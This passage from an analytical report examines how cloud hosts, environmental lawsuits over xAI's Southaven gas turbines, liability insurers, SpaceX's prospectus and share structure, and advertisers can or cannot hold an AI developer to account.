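2. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor that had taken over, left two days later. Another replacement, DiamWall, left on 15 September.
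3. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September.
4. It came back, then lost another week from 23 October, when Zayo, one of about 15 carriers at the top level of the internet, blocked it.
5. It returned on 30 October by sending its traffic through other carriers.

By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Vu and colleagues compared the days before 3 September with the days after it using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. For daily posts it was −0.89, meaning that a random day after the withdrawal would have fewer posts than a random day before it about 94% of the time. Activity at the forum's main rival didn't change significantly, so a general decline in such forums is an unlikely explanation.

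About 87% of casual users left the forum. The core members had written about 80% of the posts, and half of these members stayed. Nearly 1,500 newcomers also arrived, and for about two weeks their posts were at least twice as toxic as usual. The drop in activity may not have lasted, since activity returned to its earlier level at some point in 2023, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web. The researchers had no data on harassment away from the forum, so they couldn't tell whether its victims were safer.

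Vu and colleagues give two reasons for the recovery. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, while the forum's owner kept working and set up his own hosting company. The suppliers were also reluctant to act. Cloudflare said that it would rather act on a court order and had made an exception because of an immediate threat to life. Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web sites, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the revocation the next day, after receiving a polite message saying that only two such organisations exist. A supplier with almost no competitors has the most power over a customer, but having that power can make the supplier more hesitant to use it.

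A developer that rents all its computing power would find it much harder to recover than Kiwi Farms did. A forum fits on a few servers, and its owner can restore it from a backup. A frontier developer would have to find another cloud with thousands of spare chips, which could take months. But the largest cloud companies have a lot invested in the developers they host, which may make them reluctant to cut off service. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft could much more easily afford to lose some business from one military unit.

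### Colossus

xAI does much of its computing in its own data centres, called Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. Taft (2025) relays xAI's boast that it built the first one in 122 days, and attributes the speed partly to gas turbines that the company brought in on trailers. No cloud company can shut Colossus down, so a campaign like the one against Parler would have nobody to appeal to.

xAI still depends on others to some extent. It leases some of its chips. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund that was buying computing equipment to lease to xAI. But a lease normally protects the tenant as long as it pays, so the owner of the chips couldn't easily take them back over something Grok wrote. X also uses Cloudflare, and a fault there took both X and ChatGPT offline for several hours in November 2025. If Cloudflare withdrew on purpose,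 X would probably need days to replace it, judging by how quickly a forum with far fewer engineers did so.

### Clouds that resell Grok

Microsoft and Oracle began offering Grok to their cloud customers in 2025. A reseller can refuse to offer a model or set conditions for offering it, but it can't switch off xAI's own service.

Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 in July 2025 when Grok published antisemitic posts on X and praised Hitler. The Verge reported that Microsoft then limited the model to a few customers while it ran safety tests, and that the tests went badly. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers at the end of September, nearly three months after xAI had released it, with Microsoft's own content filters on by default. Oracle doesn't appear to have announced similar conditions, and neither company appears to have dropped Grok over its sexualised images in January 2026.

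Microsoft's conditions protected its own customers but didn't oblige xAI to change the Grok that people use on X. A reseller's refusal to sell a model would matter more to a developer that depends on business customers, because many large companies prefer to buy through a cloud they already use. Microsoft's test results would be useful to outsiders, but Microsoft didn't publish them.

### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

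A company that generates its own electricity doesn't have to wait for the local utility, but large generators need air permits. The permit requirement has given officials and residents around Memphis a way to challenge xAI that doesn't depend on any of its suppliers.

The dispute began at the first Colossus, which opened in June 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) says xAI installed 35 gas turbines there without permits. The centre represents opponents of the project, but Wittenberg's *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (2025) also reports that as many as 35 were running. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays less than a year. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The company told the Memphis television station WREG that it had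 already taken all the temporary ones out of service. A county board dismissed opponents' appeal against the permit by six votes to one in December, according to the Tri-State Defender.

By then xAI was doing the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data centre. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and needed no permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. The number then grew quickly:

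| Date | Turbines at Southaven without an air permit |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 |
| April 2026 | At least 27 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |
| End of August 2026 | 58 |

Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand, and that the regulator said xAI didn't have to. The June figure comes from court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The last figure subtracts the 11 turbines that xAI said it had shut down, as reported in Bennett's *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (2026). At their peak, the turbines had a combined capacity of nearly 1,800 megawatts, compared with 1,200 for the permanent plant that is to replace them.

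### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue polluters when regulators don't. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint separately, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, though judges often award much less.

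In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas Plant* (2026). Webull reports that the court postponed a hearing on the request planned for 24 August, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled since.

The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing in court papers in June that Grok's availability was a matter of "paramount national security". E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the department called Grok one of only four advanced models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on classified networks. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's head of AI also asked the court to dismiss the case. Cook and Chan date the Justice Department's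 formal motion to intervene to July.

The US Justice Department claimed the power to end the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI whether or not the NAACP agreed. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the department could join the case but not end it. An appeals court had just refused to pause the proceedings, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

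On 30 October Brown refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had told xAI it needed no permits, but ruled that this didn't bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. Stan notes that she also rejected xAI's argument that private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. xAI has now lost one of its main defences.

### Effects on pollution

While the lawsuit was pending, xAI made a deal with the state. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), dated 30 July, bars the company from adding mobile turbines and sets a shutdown date for each of the 69. Eleven had to stop in August, another 16 must stop by the end of December 2026, and the remaining 42 by 14 July 2027. xAI must report every two weeks on which turbines it has shut down. It must also test the emissions of the 14 with the best pollution controls.

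The order is less strict than it looks, because most of its dates apply the 12-month limit that the state had already set, and 13 turbines may run past that limit. The state also agreed that xAI had not broken Mississippi's permit rules. The lawsuit may have prompted the ban on new turbines, since the order came less than four weeks before the planned hearing, but the first turbines were about to reach their 12-month limit anyway.

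The permanent plant should be cleaner than the unpermitted turbines, which Earthjustice says could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites xAI's estimate that the 41 permanent turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants. Both figures are upper limits from interested parties, so the real reduction could be larger or smaller. The permanent turbines could also emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, and they have no shutdown date. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld their permit in November 2026 after a two-day hearing.

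At both sites xAI installed turbines before getting a permit, which gained it months of computing that no later ruling can take away. It seems to have treated water permits the same way. In July 2026 state officials discovered that it had begun building on about 30 acres in Southaven without permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that SpaceX, now a listed company, told investors the total could reach $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on a data centre there. In the autumn the company announced two more data centres in Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

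### Effects on model safety

None of this has changed Grok. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop it from running turbines without permits, require better pollution controls and impose fines. Even if the NAACP wins all of this, xAI could still train the same models with the same safeguards, using cleaner electricity.

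A sudden loss of power could slow the training of a new model, which would give regulators and researchers more time to examine the current one. But xAI would decide what to cut, and it might cut safety testing before anything that earns money. Officials also couldn't openly trade a permit for better safeguards, because air-quality law gives them no authority over chatbots. If they used a permit to punish what Grok writes, xAI could argue that they were suppressing speech, as Backpage did against the Chicago sheriff.

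The dispute did get xAI to explain itself on one subject, its power plant. The company gave the state a list of every turbine's type, output and arrival date, and published a statement about noise and pollution. The state could require this because xAI needed its permission to run the plant, but no American authority can yet withhold permission to run an AI model.

### Downloadable models

Pressure through cloud hosts, like a national ban, is weakest against models that people can download. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 model to their clouds on 29 and 30 January 2025, just as Italy was ordering DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Because R1 could be downloaded, both companies could offer it without using DeepSeek's computers.

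Large models still need expensive equipment. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Most people who want the full model therefore have to use a cloud provider, which campaigners can pressure. But campaigners would have to persuade each provider separately, and smaller versions of R1 run on an ordinary laptop. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, so closing Colossus would not affect copies already downloaded.

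## Insurers

A developer that owns its data centres can still face expensive lawsuits. Most companies buy liability insurance, which pays their legal costs and any damages up to an agreed limit. The insurer loses money when its client harms people who can sue, so it has a reason to ask how the client operates.

### What an insurer can demand

An insurer can put pressure on a client in five ways:

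1. It asks questions before offering cover. Beazley, a large insurer, now requires companies to answer a set of questions about how they manage AI, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.
2. It charges more to clients it considers riskier.
3. It attaches conditions, such as staff training or safety tests.
4. It inspects the client after losses and asks for changes before renewing the policy.
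5. It refuses to offer cover or to renew it.

A developer that wants cover must answer an insurer's questions, even if it answers nobody else's. If it answers falsely, the insurer may later be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim. But the answers stay private, and the insurer cares about what a court might make it pay, which isn't the same as the harm done. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes a practice in which cyber insurers' lawyers stop outside investigators from sharing their findings after a breach, even with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer could likewise encourage an AI developer to tell researchers nothing.

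Refusing to insure a company works best when someone else requires it to show proof of insurance. Allen gives the example of Iranian oil in 2012, when the United States reduced Iran's exports by cutting off tankers' access to the insurance they needed to dock. Frontier developers face no similar barrier, since neither American nor EU law appears to require them to have liability insurance before releasing a model.

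### The argument over regulation by insurance

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers make their clients safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers can sometimes do a regulator's job better than the government. Insurers already collect much of the information needed to set safety standards and check whether companies meet them. A condensed version published by the Cato Institute adds that officials aren't paid for performance. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, and if it reduces its clients' losses, it can cut its prices and win customers from competitors.

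Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of insurers' efforts to reduce risk only offset moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes. A discount for fitting a burglar alarm, for example, may only make up for the carelessness that the policy encouraged. Insured clients should therefore be compared with uninsured ones, and Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers face serious obstacles to reducing risk below the uninsured level.

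The disagreement depends partly on how careful the client would be without insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance can reduce harm when a client has too little reason to take care. A homeowner pays the whole cost of fireproofing a house, though the neighbours benefit too. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from the lower risk to every house. Trout thinks frontier developers also have too little reason to take care, because they are racing one another and would go bankrupt before paying the full cost of a catastrophe. That is plausible, but a company with little reason to take care may also have little reason to buy insurance.

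The record of cyber insurance partly supports both sides. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout replies that insurers have recently begun scanning clients' systems continuously and requiring basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, though if so, they took about two decades to adopt these practices.

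### Insurers and American police departments

Some of the best evidence comes from policing. Most American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, Rappaport (2017) drew on more than thirty interviews to study how these insurers influence policing. Rappaport's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) reports that insurers helped write rules on matters such as strip searches, paid for training, audited departments and rewarded those that sought accreditation. One insurer sent people to bars popular with police officers to listen to the gossip. Some insurers demanded the removal of particular officers, and towns dismissed people of every rank up to chief.

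The table shows what happened in five towns where cover was at risk. The accounts come from *How insurers can clean up police forces* (Insurance Business), *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* (Bayles, 2019), *Tennessee Mayor* (Insurance Journal, 2010) and *Lack of Liability Insurance Leads to Shut Down of Michigan Police Department* (Insurance Journal, 2014).

| Town | Pressure | Result |
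|---|---|---|
| Irwindale, California | Insurer gave it 18 months to improve | Department reformed and kept its cover |
| Rutledge, Tennessee | State advisers warned that it could lose cover | Mayor fired the police chief |
| Maywood, California | Insurer set a work plan, then withdrew cover | City closed the department |
| Sorrento, Louisiana | Insurer withdrew cover about 60 days after a warning | Residents voted to disband the department |
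| Oakley, Michigan | Insurer ended cover | Village shut the department until it could find insurance |

In Irwindale, the insurer's threat helped the department's chief, Anthony Miranda, who already wanted change. Connecticut Public (2019) recounts that when Miranda planned to bring in a new deputy, a sergeant warned him that officers would call for a vote of no confidence. The insurer's threat gave Miranda an argument that didn't depend on his popularity. Safety staff at an AI developer might use an insurer's conditions in the same way.

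Maywood is the closest of these cases to a defiant company. Its police faced 14 misconduct lawsuits in 2008, and its insurer, a risk pool run by local governments, made further cover depend on a reform plan. The city council promised to act but didn't. After the pool withdrew in 2010, a councilman told Police Magazine, "Nobody will insure us, not as long as we have the Police Department". The withdrawal ended the department, which the insurer had been unable to reform, and the county sheriff took over. Recorded violent crimes fell from 151 in 2009 to 88 in 2014. These figures don't show whether the sheriff's deputies treated residents any better, and Maywood's former chief says response times became much longer.

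These cases show that insurers can get towns to act, but they are weak evidence of how often misconduct falls. Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, tried to measure the effect in Vallejo, California. In 2018 the city left a risk pool that based its charges largely on payroll and bought cover that tied its costs more closely to its own claims. Clark compared Vallejo with a weighted mix of other Californian police agencies chosen to match its earlier record. Vallejo then solved about 30 more violent crimes a month than the comparison predicted, nearly double its earlier rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, but Clark had no comparison group for those. The study covers only one city, and the number of crimes solved does not measure how often police mistreat people.

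Insurers have less influence over their smallest and largest clients. A small town's premiums are too low to cover regular inspections, while the biggest cities usually pay claims from their own budgets. Frontier developers are more like the biggest cities than like small towns.

### Exclusions for AI

Most insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid covering it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

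- The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Approval doesn't mean an insurer will use the exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional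 policies.

Insurers have understandable reasons to exclude AI claims, since they can't easily check how a client uses AI, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. But some of the wording goes further than those reasons justify. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that it used AI.

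A blanket exclusion also does nothing for accountability, because it treats careful and careless companies alike, and neither has to answer questions or gains anything by improving. Insurers' retreat from AI may not last, however. Allen cites a May 2026 argument by Abraham and Catherine Sharkey that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is likely to develop.

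### Specialist cover

A few insurers sell cover for AI, and some require tests first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover to companies that meet its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generating AI, is a client. Armilla, a competitor, offers up to $25 million. Munich Re agrees an acceptable error rate with the client and pays out if the AI performs worse.

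AIUC's arrangement comes close to what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind. An outsider tests the product, and the insurer could lose money if the tests miss something. But companies apply for this cover voluntarily, usually to reassure their customers, so a developer that refuses outside scrutiny is unlikely to apply.

### Developers that cover their own losses

The largest developers can't buy enough insurance even if they want it. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it could face. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay.

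Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. Anthropic has also reportedly considered paying future settlements with investors' money, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its own reserve for litigation. Trout points out that a captive isn't independent enough to be a real check on its parent. A captive often passes some of its risk to outside insurers, who can ask their own questions, but the parent decides how much to pass on.

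No insurer appears to have changed how a defiant AI developer behaves. Insurance negotiations are private, so a case could have gone unnoticed, but the sums involved suggest that insurers have little leverage over a large developer.

### A worked example

Insurers set a premium by taking the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, and adding an amount for expenses, profit and the capital they must hold in reserve. Suppose that amount is half the expected loss, and that better safeguards would halve the chance of a claim. The figures below are invented, except for the developer's $300 million coverage limit, which matches the limit reported for OpenAI.

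| | Business customer using a chatbot | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of claim | $5 million | $300 million |
| Yearly chance without safeguards | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss without safeguards | $100,000 | $30 million |
| Premium without safeguards | $150,000 | $45 million |
| Yearly chance with safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| Expected loss with safeguards | $50,000 | $15 million |
| Premium with safeguards | $75,000 | $22.5 million |
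| Yearly saving on the premium | $75,000 | $22.5 million |

If the business customer earns $500,000 a year in profit, the saving equals 15% of that profit. If the safeguards cost $40,000, the saving on the premium alone exceeds their cost. The customer may also lose contracts if it can't show its own clients that it has cover.

The developer saves 300 times as much money, but the saving matters little to a company its size. If the developer is worth $500 billion, the saving is 0.0045% of its value. If its revenue is $20 billion a year, it takes in that much in about ten hours. If the safeguards delayed a new model by a few days, that could easily cost the developer more than the lower premium saved.

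Insurers might have more influence on a defiant developer through its customers. They could charge a business more for using a model that no outsider has tested, which could lead the business to switch to another. Customers have good reason to care, because OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Allen says other developers offer similar terms. But only a few companies sell frontier models, so even large customers have limited bargaining power. This route also has little effect on a developer that earns most of its money from consumers or advertising.

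### Compulsory insurance

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require developers to buy insurance, citing the rules for nuclear power. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, with a federal backstop behind both. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, with compulsory insurance as a fallback. In a mutual, competitors would have a financial reason to examine each other's safety practices, and no single developer would control the insurer.

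The nuclear comparison has limits. Allen notes that a reactor accident happens at one known site under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. Governments can't sensibly require more cover than anyone will sell. Officials who pressed insurers to drop a developer over what its chatbot writes would face the limits the Supreme Court set in *NRA v. Vullo*.

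Even a modest insurance requirement could still make a developer answer an insurer's questions. If the law set minimum coverage at $300 million, the premium would be as trivial to a large developer as it is in the example, but the developer couldn't legally operate until an insurer agreed to cover it.

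## Investors, advertisers and large customers

A developer that sells shares to the public has to answer publicly some of the questions that insurers ask in private. American securities law requires it to publish a prospectus describing the material risks to its business, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a false statement or a serious omission without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

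xAI published no prospectus while it was private. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and listed its own shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in June, so it had to tell investors about Grok.

### The SpaceX prospectus

In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors much more about Grok's problems than xAI usually told reporters:

- Authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images without consent, or sexualised images of children.
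- It was defending lawsuits over the same allegations, including proposed class actions.
- It could lose access to some markets, which had happened before.
- Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried "heightened risks", including exploitative images, a backlash from advertisers, and limits on where it could sell the product.

The warning about markets was already in a draft journalists saw in April. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) points out that such warnings help protect a company from later lawsuits and don't mean it expects the events to happen. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Admitting that the two modes were risky also didn't commit SpaceX to changing them.

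Accounting rules require a company to set money aside for a legal loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that by May 2026 SpaceX had reserved more than $500 million, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). A reserve shrinks when a company pays claims or lowers its estimate, and the total doesn't show which happened here. The reserve also covers privacy and patent disputes (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX expects to pay over the images.

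Even $500 million is about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation that SpaceX was seeking. Whether a risk is material depends on the company's size, so a lawsuit that xAI would have had to describe if it had listed on its own may be too small for SpaceX to mention. A developer can therefore become less transparent by joining a larger company, although in this case SpaceX's listing produced the first detailed disclosure.

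### Complaints about omissions

On 16 June, four days after SpaceX's listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with ties to trade unions, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC objected that SpaceX hadn't told investors that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or mentioned Musk's March post that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have made SpaceX consider whether xAI was still worth the $250 billion set in the merger.

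The prospectus does include "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition" in a general list of setbacks that an AI business may suffer. SpaceX also warned there that Apple or Google could remove its apps, but didn't mention that Apple had threatened to remove Grok in January.

A company can break the law by telling investors that something might happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. SpaceX could reply that the departures were public knowledge and that Apple never removed Grok.

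The SEC declined to comment on SOC's complaint, and SpaceX didn't immediately reply to Bloomberg. No correction or SEC action appears to have followed. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it couldn't sue as an investor.

SOC was also waiting for the SEC to publish its correspondence with SpaceX. SEC staff send a company questions about its draft prospectus, and the SEC normally releases the questions and answers some weeks after the review ends. This exchange comes closer to accountability than the prospectus, because officials can press for a better answer. But their questions cover what investors need to know, which may have little to do with whether Grok is safe.

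The SEC has more power when an executive makes a false statement. In August 2018 Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's other shareholders. The SEC sued him that September, and he settled within two days. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, he stepped down as chairman for at least three years, and Tesla agreed to have a lawyer approve some of his posts. He has not returned as chairman. The approval requirement worked less well, and by February 2019 the SEC was accusing him of ignoring it.

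### Answers to reporters since the listing

xAI seems slightly more willing to answer the press than it was, but the evidence is thin. It sent The Philadelphia Inquirer an automated insult in December 2025 and gave Reuters no immediate reply in April 2026. In November it gave the Associated Press a statement of several sentences after Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes the company as calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". The company said that it had promptly tightened its protections when people misused the image tool.

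That answer has substance, since a reporter can check whether the protections work. But most companies would speak up if two states sued them on the same day. xAI had also answered some questions before the listing, such as those from a Memphis television station about its turbines. The merger brought in new managers as well as public shareholders, so even a lasting change would be hard to attribute to the listing.

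### Votes at SpaceX

Investors who don't like what they read can sell their shares or try to change the company's management. SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had put his share of the votes at 79% and his share of the equity at about 42%.

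SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives the number of shares on 15 October 2026:

| | Shares | Votes | Percentage of shares | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 8.25 billion | 8.25 billion | 61% | 13% |
| Class B | 5.33 billion | 53.3 billion | 39% | 87% |

Class B shares together carry more than six times as many votes as Class A shares. Class B holders also have the right to elect a majority of the board, which appoints the chief executive, so Musk can choose most of the people who would have to dismiss him. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts companies that one person controls, and SpaceX told investors it would use such exemptions.

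Large investors objected before SpaceX's share sale, while they could still refuse to buy. In May 2026 the New York State Comptroller, the New York City Comptroller and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to oppose a share structure that gave one class extra votes. They wanted equal votes for all shares, an end date for the extra votes and a mostly independent board. They also opposed compulsory arbitration, which would keep shareholders' disputes out of open court. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing. SpaceX kept the two share classes and went ahead on 12 June. It had enough willing buyers to raise $75 billion without needing the pension funds.

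### How investors removed Travis Kalanick

Uber's investors had much more success in June 2017. That February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and other scandals followed, including the software that hid cars from inspectors. On 20 June two partners from the venture capital firm Benchmark brought Uber's co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, a letter from five major investors asking him to resign. He did so that evening.

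The five investors held about 40% of the votes, and Kalanick held about 16%. The letter had no legal force, and he had allies among the other shareholders, so he might have survived a vote. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and expected to raise more money, which would have been difficult while its main backers publicly opposed its chief executive.

Kalanick kept his seat on the board, and Benchmark sued him that August to undo his power to fill three others. In October the board agreed to end the extra votes that some shares carried, and the change took effect in January 2018 with a large investment from the Japanese company SoftBank. Kalanick's successor apologised to Londoners when the city refused to renew Uber's licence, so replacing him did change how the company dealt with officials, although serious safety failures continued.

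Votes alone don't explain why some founders go and others stay:

| Founder and company | Founder's votes | Company's finances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis Kalanick, Uber, 2017 | About 16% | Heavy losses, more fundraising ahead | Resigned within a day |
| Adam Neumann, WeWork, 2019 | More than half | Close to running out of cash | Resigned as chief executive |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (then Facebook), 2019 | About 58% | Very profitable | Stayed |
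| Elon Musk, SpaceX, 2026 | 82.4% at listing | $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September | Stayed |

Neumann, who co-founded the office-rental company WeWork, could have outvoted everyone else, but he left because investors had refused to buy its shares at anything near the expected price and the company couldn't survive without SoftBank's money. At Facebook, about 68% of the votes from outside shareholders supported replacing Zuckerberg with an independent chairman, but he defeated the proposal with his own votes.

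SpaceX is in a much stronger position than WeWork was, but investors could demand conditions if it has to raise money again in a bad year. It lost $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had $29 billion of debt, and it plans to spend heavily on data centres and rockets. DeepSeek was even less exposed to investor pressure when regulators began investigating it in 2025, because its money came from a hedge fund run by its founder.

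Investors may also use their power against oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had explained little, which made their decision hard to defend. Even so, people with a financial stake in OpenAI sided with the chief executive over the board responsible for supervising him.

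### The advertisers who left X

Advertisers can leave faster than investors can. Most have no long-term contract with X, as SpaceX acknowledged to investors, and they can move their money to another site the same day. The company, then called Twitter, depended heavily on advertisers when Musk bought it in October 2022. Advertising had brought in $4.5 billion in 2021, about 89% of its revenue.

Within weeks General Motors, Volkswagen, Pfizer and others had paused their advertising, mostly because they feared their ads would appear beside hateful posts. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Another group, including IBM, Apple and Disney, left that November after he endorsed an antisemitic post and the watchdog Media Matters published its report on ads next to neo-Nazi content. He later called his post foolish, but told the departing companies, with an obscenity,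 not to advertise. The research firm eMarketer estimated X's 2024 advertising revenue at about $1.9 billion.

X responded to the loss of money by giving advertisers more control over where their ads appeared. From December 2022 it let them keep ads away from posts containing words they chose, and in 2023 it added settings for avoiding sensitive material. But users had fewer protections, because X was letting thousands of suspended users return and had dismissed many of its content moderators.

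X's loss of advertising is the best test so far of whether customers can discipline a Musk company, because the loss was large and lasted for years. The pressure failed partly because X came to depend less on advertising. Musk could cover losses himself, and X cut most of its staff and sold subscriptions and data. In March 2025 xAI bought X in a deal that valued it at $33 billion after subtracting debt, compared with the $44 billion Musk had paid. X now belongs to a company with far more money.

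Some advertisers had begun to return by 2025. eMarketer forecast growth of about 16% for that year. Musk's closeness to the new administration may have made companies more cautious about staying away.

### Lawsuits and official pressure against boycotts

X also sued the advertisers in August 2024, accusing the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies of organising an illegal boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. The alliance, a voluntary body that set standards for where members' advertisements should appear, closed within days, saying the case had drained its resources. X later added more companies to the suit, including Lego, Nestlé and Shell.

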